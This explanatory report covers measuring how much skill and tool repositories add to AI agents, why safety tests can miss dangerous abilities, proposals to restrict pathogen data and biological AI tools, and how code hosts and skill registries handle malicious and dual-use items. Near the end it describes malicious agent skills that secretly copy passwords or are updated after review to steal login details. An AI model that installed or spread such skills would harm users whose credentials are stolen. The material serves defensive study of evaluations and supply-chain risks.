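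To calculate the compute-equivalent gain from an improvement, such as a tool, a better prompt or a way of choosing between several answers, researchers first measure the score that a model trained with compute C gets with the improvement. Then they estimate C′, the training compute that would produce the same score without it. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

Toolformer, for example, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20 times as many. With its calculator, search engine and other tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 20. It gained nothing significant on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

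Their estimates for other systems varied just as much. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a web browser, gained about 13 on questions needing long answers. A system that looked up similar passages in a large text database gained 43 on one set of texts and almost nothing on two others. Teaching a model to use such tools usually cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023, so they are not a guide to current agents. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could use only models that other researchers had compared. They also relied on strong assumptions, including that developers trained each model as efficiently as possible, but later researchers found that GPT-3 had too little training data for its size. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute, in which case "more than 20" is too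 high. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative together.

The measure is undefined for many repositories. For example, no amount of extra training on old data would give a model the height of the Muskegon River on a date after its training ended, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about agents that do things a bare language model can't, and they give no estimate for many of them.

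Later researchers have mostly applied the idea to training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lets the multiplier vary with the amount of compute, since some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The same may be true of repositories, and if so, a figure measured on a small model is a poor guide to the figure for a large one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that its estimates can't account for differences in training data, which developers often keep secret.

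A simpler method, which needs no compute figures, is to compare a smaller model with skills to a larger model without them. In the original SkillsBench, Haiku 4.5 with skills passed 27.7% of tasks and Opus 4.5 without them passed 22.0%. On those tasks, adding skills to Haiku helped more than switching to Opus. This comparison gives no universal unit, but anyone can check it, and it helps users decide whether to pay for a better model or look for better instructions.

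### What to compare the repository with

Most studies compare an agent that has the repository with one that has no help. That comparison is right for measuring the total effect, but few people who lost access to a repository would give up. They would search the web, try more times or write what they needed, and the repository's measured gain depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with.

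#### Extra text and extra effort

An agent with a skill also has more text to read and often works longer. In Shaposhnikov and colleagues' tests, 16 of the 19 models read more tokens with skills than without. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 26% more, and its cost per task rose from $2.66 to $3.26. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench has no control for this, such as giving agents irrelevant text of the same length.

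Extra attempts alone can raise an agent's score by several points. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that automatically rewrite an agent's harness to improve its results. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, agents averaged 68.2% with one attempt. Letting them make five attempts and pick the one they judged best raised this to 72.3%. Spending a similar budget on rewriting the harness gave 67.4%, slightly below the single-attempt score.

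The study didn't test repositories, but the same check would work for them. Public skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.7 points on an earlier version of this benchmark, about as much as the extra attempts added here. If searching for and reading skills takes as long as a few more attempts, the user may be better off having the agent make those attempts instead.

#### The web, or the agent's own work

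An agent that can search the web can find much of what a public repository contains. It can look up a gauge's station number with one query, so a list of station numbers would add little. Tested code and warnings learned from experience are harder to replace, though SkillAlchemy used web research to produce skills about as good as the human-written ones.

The gain looks very different when the comparison is with a skill the agent had to write without such research. In the later SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 19.7 points higher with human-written skills than with no skill, and 11.3 points lower with skills it wrote itself. The gap between human-written and self-written skills was therefore 31.0 points. That figure overstates what the repository adds, because an agent free to choose would do better to skip writing the skill.

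Self-written skills can do better than this. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), models wrote skills from records of earlier attempts, and the skills helped in 75% of the pairings tested and hurt in the other 25%. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, used records of a strong model's work to write skills for three weaker ones, whose pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Most of the gain was on tasks the strong model had solved. This is a fairly pure case of substitution, since the skills passed on what the strong model could do and the weaker ones couldn't. The researchers work for Zep, which sells the system. Their main tests reused the same tasks, so the results don't show whether the skills would help with new ones.

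The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone considering whether to restrict a repository should compare it with what people would use instead, including other copies of it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the total, P(m, r), more than the gain, because if an agent can do something dangerous with public tools, it matters little whether the tools or the model contributed more.

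### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

An average can hide a large change on one task. In the later SkillsBench, the ten tasks that benefited most gained an average of 67.0 points, accounting for nearly half the total gain across all 87 tasks. On one of them, detecting network intrusions, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%, which raised the benchmark's average by less than one point.

If a dangerous task behaved the same way, an agent could go from never succeeding to succeeding four times in five while the average barely changed. Improvements on harmless tasks don't make up for that. Testers should therefore report dangerous tasks individually and run them many times. An agent that fails all three runs of a task could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 30 straight failures, the limit is about 10%.

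#### Weak elicitation

Testers also have to get the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. A poor prompt, a short time limit or a badly configured tool can make a capable model look harmless. In a mild example, the medical agent's database queries all came back empty until researchers fixed its name search.

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. They have given models tools for these tests since at least GPT-4, whose card describes chemistry tools. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as earlier models on a set of biology questions, except on one kind of laboratory planning problem when it had bioinformatics tools. The institutes would have missed that difference if they had tested o1 only without tools.

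Whether current tests give models enough resources is disputed. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In one biological design test, the model had two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and one million tokens. Human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the humans still had two to ten times more resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. The right limit depends on what a real user could afford, but one million tokens is not a generous allowance for an agent, given that one model read an average of 1.6 million in Shaposhnikov and colleagues' much more ordinary coding tasks.

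OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, about its alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A similar caution applies to measuring what a repository adds, because a model that can't do a task with one set of tools may manage it with another. Developers could make their results easier to interpret by listing the databases and software each model could reach and running the same tasks without them.

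Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches a dangerous level in tests, to allow for tools that other people might add after release. The size of the buffer would depend on how much such tools usually add to a model's abilities, which nobody has measured well for dangerous tasks.

#### Tests that go stale

A model's weights can stay the same while the repositories around it grow. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2.01 million in a later snapshot. The second count covers more sources and includes duplicates, so the true growth was smaller. Even so, a test from January is a poor guide to what an agent could find a few months later.

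Over time, benchmark tasks also become less useful for measuring what a repository adds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no repository could improve its score there. Copies of a benchmark's skills can also end up in public registries or training data, which raises the baseline score of agents that aren't given the skills and makes the repository look less useful than it is.

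### A test that varies the model and the repository

A better test would run several models in every condition to show how the gain changes with the model, the repository and the baseline. For example, a team measuring what a public collection of skills for environmental data adds could run four models, from a cheap open one to the strongest available, in the same harness.

| What the agent has | What the comparison shows |
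|---|---|
| No help | The starting score |
| Irrelevant skills of the same length | The effect of extra text |
| Web search, with the collection and known copies blocked | What a user could find elsewhere |
| Time to write its own tool or skill | What the agent could replace itself |
| A copy of the collection from a year ago, with search | The value of older material |
| Today's collection, with search | The gain in ordinary use, and the effect of a year's growth |
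| Skills from today's collection that an expert picked | How much the agent loses by having to search |

Every condition gets the same limit on time and spending. An agent that finishes early can try again and submit the attempt it thinks is better, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Otherwise, gains from extra effort could be mistaken for gains from the repository.

The team should choose its test tasks before anyone knows whether the skills help with them, and adjust the prompts and tools on separate practice tasks. Wang and colleagues found that automatically improved harnesses carried over poorly to new tasks, and a repository tuned on the test tasks would have the same problem. Scoring each run twice, once with partial credit and once as all-or-nothing, would show whether the conclusion depends on the scoring rule.

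To see which kind of effect the collection has, the team compares a strong model's gain with a weak one's:

difference = gain(strong, r) − gain(weak, r)

If the strong and weak models gain about the same amount, the effect looks additive. If the strong model gains more and both models' pass rates rise by about the same ratio, the effect is closer to multiplicative. If the strong model gains less, the collection is probably substituting for knowledge that model already has, unless its pass rate is near the top of the scale. Repeating this comparison for each pair of models would reveal any peak in gains among mid-strength models, which a test with only two models would miss.

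Measuring this difference takes many runs because it combines the chance errors of four pass rates. With 80 tasks and ten attempts at each, every model has 800 runs per condition. If those runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about seven points either way. That would be small enough to detect a gap like the one Yang and colleagues found on their selected tasks, but not a gap of two or three points.

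Testing four models under seven conditions would take 22,400 runs, or about $32,000 at the average costs that Shaposhnikov and colleagues report for Haiku 4.5, GLM 5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with skills. A smaller team could drop the conditions that use the year-old copy and the irrelevant text, but should keep at least one baseline in which the agent can look for help elsewhere.

To measure a dangerous ability, the team would use the same design with harmless stand-in tasks, and report the result for each task and the highest score any setup reached. It would also save the exact version of the collection it used and publish the list of tools. When a new model comes out, another team could run only that model through the seven conditions and add the latest version of the collection as an eighth.

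## Proposals to restrict pathogen data and biological tools

Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict the riskiest biological data and software without waiting for better measurements, because the material can't be taken back once it is public. Two proposals from early 2026 rely on managed access, which limits access to users who meet stated criteria, with stricter checks for riskier items. One would cover new data about viruses, and the other would cover biological AI tools.

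### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave nearly everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by an overlapping group, gives the details and sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

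| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users who meet basic criteria, with monitoring |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
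| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

The BDL names resemble those of the biosafety levels (BSL) that laboratories use, but the two systems are unrelated, so an experiment in a BSL-3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

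BDL-1 covers sequences and structures, which describe what a virus is made of. The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which describes what a virus or one of its proteins does, such as how well an altered version works in an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues consider functional data riskier because cells and bodies are so complex that a model probably can't work out a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this became common.

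At BDL-1, a database would log who downloaded what, limit how much each user could take, and flag unusual activity. From BDL-3 upwards, approved researchers would bring their own programs to the data in a secure computer system called a trusted research environment. They could take out only results that had passed a check. Some other suggested protections are not ready. Watermarks that would trace leaked data, for example, don't reliably survive editing or laboratory work.

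#### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that scientists would use to classify their data before collecting it. A local or regional committee would then check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind private companies, whereas much American research oversight applies only to institutions that take government money.

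The board would have no power over existing data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to act before a dataset becomes generally available, because restricting a file that thousands of people have copied would do little except burden honest users.

Even with that limit, taken literally, the definition of BDL-1 covers every new genome of a virus that infects plants, so someone studying a tomato disease would have to put their sequences behind a login. The board could narrow the definition, and probably should if most biologists are to accept the system.

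### Why restrict data rather than models

Bloomfield and colleagues think data is a good point of control for AI models because laboratory measurements take money and expertise to produce, while computing power and programming skills are widely available. Demand for data also seems likely to last. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep relying on patterns learned from large datasets.

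Some developers already choose to leave viral data out of their models. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a co-author of the proposal, says developers have to guess which data to leave out because no expert guidance exists. Other developers can also still use the data while it remains on the web. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release their models openly with less worry if the riskiest data were harder to get.

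According to the abstract of the *Science* article, researchers endorsed an earlier, more general appeal to keep AI from harmful uses such as bioweapons development. That appeal called for controls on access to data, but the five levels came later. Axios reports instead that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework itself.

### What models lose without viral data

The case for data controls depends on models doing worse without the data. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the version it released openly. Removing them made the model much worse at predicting how changes affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse on other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and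 fungi. Evo 2 then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. This is weaker evidence because there was no otherwise identical Evo 2 trained on those viruses to compare it with.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison with ESM-2, an older protein model. They trained it with and without viral proteins at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Two of the researchers had also worked on the BDL proposal.

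In one test, the models ranked altered versions of a protein by how well they should work, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. With the full training data, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins. Without viral data, it scored only 0.071 higher. On other proteins, the improvement was about 0.23 either way. Leaving out viral data therefore lowered larger models' scores more, and only on viral proteins, which is encouraging for a safeguard that must keep working as models grow.

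The loss was very uneven, however. For the largest model, the average score on 31 viral experiments fell by 0.124, and more than half of that drop came from six experiments on a single virus family. Scores for two other families barely changed. On a simpler test, predicting hidden parts of a sequence, the models' performance fell most on the families they had originally learned best. Withholding data may therefore achieve little for families that a model has learned little about.

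Maiwald and colleagues also tried leaving out data on only some virus families. The models lost ability mostly on those families, which suggests that controls on data about a few dangerous viruses could work without making models worse for everyone else. Further training recovered much of the lost ability.

The researchers trained each model only once, and ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how changes in those scores relate to the risk of real harm.

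### Data an agent looks up

All these experiments concern training data, but an agent that looks data up while it works needs far less. Training a model may take many thousands of measurements, while an agent choosing between two designs may need only one.

Bloomfield and colleagues define their levels by what an AI system could learn, so they had training in mind. But the controls apply to the dataset whatever the user wants it for. Without an approved account, a developer could not download a new BDL-1 database and an agent could not search it. At BDL-3, an agent could use the data only if the operators of the secure environment gave it access.

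The controls would still be better at preventing people from training models on the data than at preventing them from looking things up. A download limit slows copying of a whole database but does not stop someone from retrieving a single entry. The board might also exempt small datasets, since Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that its rules could depend on the quantity of data. A dataset too small to train a useful model could still contain the answer to an agent's question. An approved scientist could also let an agent use their account, and the log would then show the scientist's name and perhaps an unusual number of searches.

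The levels would not limit either use of data that is already public. For instance, the rules would not cover the laboratory measurements hidden from agents in DRYLAB-Bench, because those measurements already exist.

Leaving data out of training may also protect less when a model can look things up. Maiwald and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to protein models that retrieve related sequences before making a prediction, because the retrieved sequences could supply the information missing from training. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a search tool, though nobody seems to have tested how much of the lost ability searching would restore.

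### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published the other proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), in January 2026. It focuses on the finished tools and draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, including people who had already tried managed access.

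Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels and distinguish two kinds of access. A user who gets the full model can run it privately, change it, share it and remove any safeguards. With access through an API, users send requests and receive results without ever holding the model, so the developer can watch how they use it and cut them off. Carter and Butchello therefore allow lighter checks for API access.

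| Risk level | Example | Who could have the full model | Who could use a monitored service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many kinds of protein or DNA, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
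| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Developers would choose a level by comparing their tool with a list of ways people might misuse it. A tool might move up a level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

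A provider could check that a user is legitimate simply by confirming an email address and the person's membership in a relevant institution. If the user also has to show a reason for access, the provider might hold a video call or ask for identification, and would look for publications or other signs of scientific work. For a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. Companies that make DNA to order often do more when a customer wants a sequence resembling part of a pathogen. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks reasonable for software, which supplies no physical material.

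Once people have access, the provider can look for unusual activity, such as a sudden surge in requests, and screen requests for high-risk pathogens. A few of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that a monitored service with basic identity checks would also make it harder for general AI models and bots to use a tool. But the framework requires no identity check for services at the two lowest levels, so agents could use those freely. Carter and Butchello say that many monitoring methods need more development before they can detect real risks without hindering useful work.

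Some companies already offer tiered access, partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model.

### How health researchers control access

Medical researchers have worked with restricted data for years. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommends dbGaP, a US National Institutes of Health database that links people's genes to their health, as a model for controlling access to biological data. Researchers who want the more sensitive datasets must sign an agreement and get a committee's approval, and they can use the most sensitive data only on approved cloud systems.

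In England, OpenSAFELY lets researchers study patients' records without handling them directly. Researchers submit programs that run where the records are stored, a public log lists every job, and only checked results leave the system. OpenSAFELY is one of the trusted research environments that Bloomfield and colleagues hope to copy.

These systems show that scientists can do useful research under access controls, but they also have drawbacks. NIH committees can take months to consider a request, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. For these reasons, Bloomfield and colleagues want fixed deadlines and an independent appeal.

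Pathogen data would also be harder to protect than health data in one respect. Health researchers can usually publish an average over thousands of patients without revealing anything about any one of them. Scientists working with pathogen data may want to take away a trained AI model, and that model could itself have the dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore prohibit researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. The new environments would also need much more computing power, because existing ones have not hosted large AI training runs.

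### Objections and replies

#### Delay in an outbreak

The COVID-19 pandemic is a difficult case for limiting access to virus data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers what would have happened if the BDL system had been in place at the start of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that functional data might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

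Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions during an outbreak. But according to the post, a panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew how serious it was, and might not even have met yet. The longer paper exempts pathogens "causing a significant and ongoing disease outbreak", but this doesn't settle the objection, because experts could have disagreed in early January about whether the outbreak was significant.

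An exemption could instead start automatically when doctors report a new human virus, and end only if the panel revokes it. That would avoid most of the delay, but also release data on a dangerous new virus before anyone had considered how people might misuse it.

The lowest level of control would probably have done little harm during the pandemic. Scientists shared millions of coronavirus genomes through GISAID, a database that requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Requiring approval for each use, as at BDL-3, could have caused a much more serious delay.

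#### Unequal access for researchers

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at famous universities. A scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications, no institutional email address and nobody the provider knows how to contact. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person rather than an automated system judge unusual cases.

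They also argue that a monitored service can reach more people than an open release. A laboratory without powerful computers or a machine-learning specialist can't do much with a downloaded model, but it could use a well-designed website. This is a good reply for scientists who only want a tool's results, but a weaker one for those who want to examine or modify the model.

Developers who restrict access to these tools may also get no credit for the release from promotion committees. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same Virginia academic, notes that universities took years to start rewarding scientists even for releasing open software. Somebody also has to pay to keep a restricted service running. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, which would help cover that cost but would not help developers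 get promoted.

#### Data that is already public

Anyone who wants to train a model on viruses can already use decades of public data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and their proposal rests on the assumption that future data will matter more. That assumption seems reasonable for functional data, since new experiments can produce much larger and more detailed datasets than older ones. It is weaker for sequences, because the public collections are already large and a new genome may add little.

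#### Countries that do not join

If one country restricts a kind of data and another publishes it, anyone can still download it. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. They argue that no country benefits when dangerous abilities spread, and cite the Human Genome Project as a case where countries agreed on how to share data.

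The United States might achieve something by acting first. American laboratories produce most of the data that would fall into the higher levels, according to the summary of a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode about the proposal (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). That advantage could shrink, because China's National GeneBank already combines large biological collections with government-controlled facilities for analysing and making DNA. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes a further difficulty, which is that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do if a government or company trained it on secret data.

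#### Judging the risk in advance

Scientists would have to classify a dataset before collecting it, when they don't yet know what it contains or what future models could do with it. Pannu told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict AI's progress, which she considers a reason to prepare for the worst cases. But a board that guesses wrong could also restrict harmless data for years. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and want the board to revise them regularly as evidence comes in.

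They also criticise older American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people interpret such wording differently. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, which they expect the board to replace with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until someone writes that list, nobody can tell how many experiments the rules would affect or how consistently committees would apply them.

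Carter and Butchello face a similar problem with biological tools. No standard method exists for assigning risk levels to the tools, and many developers lack the biosecurity expertise for a full assessment. A developer who wants to publish openly also has a reason to choose a low level.

### What had changed by late 2026

The United States had not adopted either system. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no federal framework for judging the risks of biological training data. They want NIH to extend the dbGaP approach to more of the data used in AI, and Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to disclose the kinds of biological data they train on. In October, Maiwald and colleagues still described the BDL controls as a proposal.

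Members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation in June that would designate biological data a strategic national resource. That label could justify guarding the data against foreign rivals as much as against would-be attackers, and it does not by itself separate riskier data from the rest. An executive order issued the same month set up voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models before release, but the reviews cover only cybersecurity.

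Other new American rules concern laboratory work. A policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens had come out by early August, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, a problem Bloomfield and colleagues hope to avoid with precise categories. Later that month, NIH proposed a broader biosafety policy and invited comments until 19 October. The policy would cover laboratory research with biohazards, such as disease-causing organisms and toxins, according to NIH's summary of changes (2026).

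The United States comes closest to a binding control on this kind of data through its export rules for laboratory equipment. Since January 2025, the Department of Commerce has restricted exports of some advanced instruments, partly to limit the biological datasets that rival countries can generate with them.

Most major databases remained open. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list the sequence databases GenBank and UniProt as mostly public and the Protein Data Bank as fully public. Where access to virus data or biological tools was restricted, as with GISAID and AlphaFold 3, the organisations running them set their own terms.

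## How code hosts and skill registries police what they carry

Code hosts and skill registries also set their own terms, and they face two problems. A malicious item, such as a calendar skill that secretly copies the user's passwords, harms the person who installs it. A dual-use item works as described but can also help someone who means harm, as public penetration-testing tools did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

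Most scanning looks for malicious items. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that infers from a skill's description what the skill should need to do, then looks for behaviour that doesn't fit. Running commands is normal for a skill that deploys software but suspicious for one that formats documents. This method is little use against dual-use items such as network scanners, because they do what their descriptions say. Whether they cause harm depends on who runs them and whether that person has permission, which can't be determined from the files. Hosts therefore handle dual-use items mainly through written policy.

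### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server software. Eight days later a security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub took the code down within hours. Many people alleged that GitHub had acted on Microsoft's behalf, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. GitHub said its policies prohibited exploits for flaws under active attack.

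In November 2020 GitHub's written rules prohibited content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits", but didn't explain what made an exploit active. Read strictly, the rule could have covered Metasploit, which GitHub hosted throughout, so critics had reason to ask why GitHub had enforced it when a Microsoft product was involved. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, defended the removal because tens of thousands of Exchange servers still lacked the fix.

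At the end of April, GitHub proposed clearer rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) and invited comments until 1 June. Security researchers also objected to this draft, which would have banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Jason Lang of the security company TrustedSec, quoted in SecurityWeek, thought this would make GitHub police what counts as harm. He wrote that one person might have a single demonstration exploit in mind and another all of Metasploit. Robert Graham of Errata Security pointed out that attackers had already automated the download of his code, so he would technically be breaking the rule without doing anything himself.

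The version that GitHub adopted on 4 June addresses much of this. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security research and promises to assume good intentions. It bans only using its platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which it defines as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. Users have a right to appeal.

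#### The policy in 2026

The main rules were the same in July 2026. GitHub allows dual-use content and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver an exploit or malware. It usually puts the content behind a login, and disables or removes it only as a last resort. It keeps restrictions temporary where feasible and does not try to purge copies. Under this wording, the Exchange code might well have stayed up, since attackers could have copied it and run their attacks without GitHub, though the decision would still be GitHub's.

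GitHub also owns npm, the JavaScript package registry, which it regards as a place for installing and running code rather than for research. The distinction made sense when researchers read code on GitHub and programmers installed packages from npm. But people now install many agent skills straight from GitHub repositories, so the same files are used for both reading and running, and the distinction is harder to maintain.

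GitHub has also considered stricter treatment for one group of dual-use tools. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (GitHub, 2024) targeted software for election disinformation, harassment and other deceptive uses, while trying to leave legitimate uses alone. Such a tool may work as intended for the person who installs it, so a malware scanner would have nothing to detect.

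### What the registries check

The official MCP Registry mainly verifies publishers' identities. Publishers must prove they control a GitHub account or an internet domain before they can list a server under its name. When the registry launched, its maintainers promised to remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but warned users to expect little or no moderation. They left security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy the official list. Removed entries are labelled "deleted" but remain visible to software, so those marketplaces can drop them too.

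ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, started with few controls. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish. In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, then added a reporting button, and ClawHub now automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. Automatic hiding is quick, but it also lets four people acting together hide a skill they merely dislike.

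ClawHub next began sending new skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says findings about early malicious campaigns prompted the partnership. ClawHub now combines evidence from several scanners into a single verdict. It also has a badge for verified publishers and a queue of reported skills for staff to examine, according to the *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report* from OpenClaw Launchpad, an independent website.

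A registry has to scan every update as well as every new skill, because publishers can change a skill after it passes the first check. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes an investigation by Zenity Labs, published in August 2026, into attackers who cloned skills and later added code that stole login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Attackers can also evade scanners, so a clean result doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

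AI companies' own directories are smaller and more selective. Anthropic opened one in December 2025 with skills built by Atlassian, Canva, Notion, Stripe and other partners, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Opens Claude Agent Skills Standard, Adds Partner Directory and Enterprise Controls*. The same month, OpenAI began accepting outside developers' apps for ChatGPT, which it reviews before listing. A company that knows its publishers can contact them when something goes wrong, but it could not vet a million skills this way.

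Employers can add their own checks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Anthropic lets business customers manage their staff's skills from one place. If an employer approves 40 skills for its accountants and they can't install others themselves, it doesn't need to judge the rest of the publicly available skills.

### Who controls the skill format

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the skill format to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic had founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block in December 2025, and had already given it MCP. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the transfer covers the name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation. More than 70 agent platforms support the format, and people have published about a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million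 times.

Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals. Jones announces for the foundation in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the standard. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that Anthropic has proposed numbered releases of the specification, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security guidelines. Until now the specification had no version number, so a developer could not easily tell which rules a tool followed.

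After the transfer, the foundation can influence what information a skill carries, but it does not control ClawHub or any other registry and can't delete a bad skill. A SKILL.md file needs only a name and a description, so once someone copies it, nothing in it reliably identifies the author or the version. If a later release of the format added a signed record of both, registries could trace copies much more easily. Registries and agent platforms would also have to check for valid signatures, because a malicious publisher could leave them out.

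### How often an alarm is right

In May 2026, JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* reported finding 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh. JFrog, which sells security software and a private registry for skills, said it had first filtered out many false positives. The count confirms that the problem is real, but a registry also needs to know what share of its skills is malicious to judge whether a scanner's alarms are worth acting on.

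Suppose 1% of a registry's 10,000 skills are malicious, and its scanner flags 90% of the malicious skills and 5% of the harmless ones. The scanner will flag 90 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms will be correct.

Scanning is still worthwhile in this example. Of the 9,415 skills that pass, ten are malicious, so the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But a registry that deleted everything its scanner flagged would remove more than five harmless skills for every malicious one.

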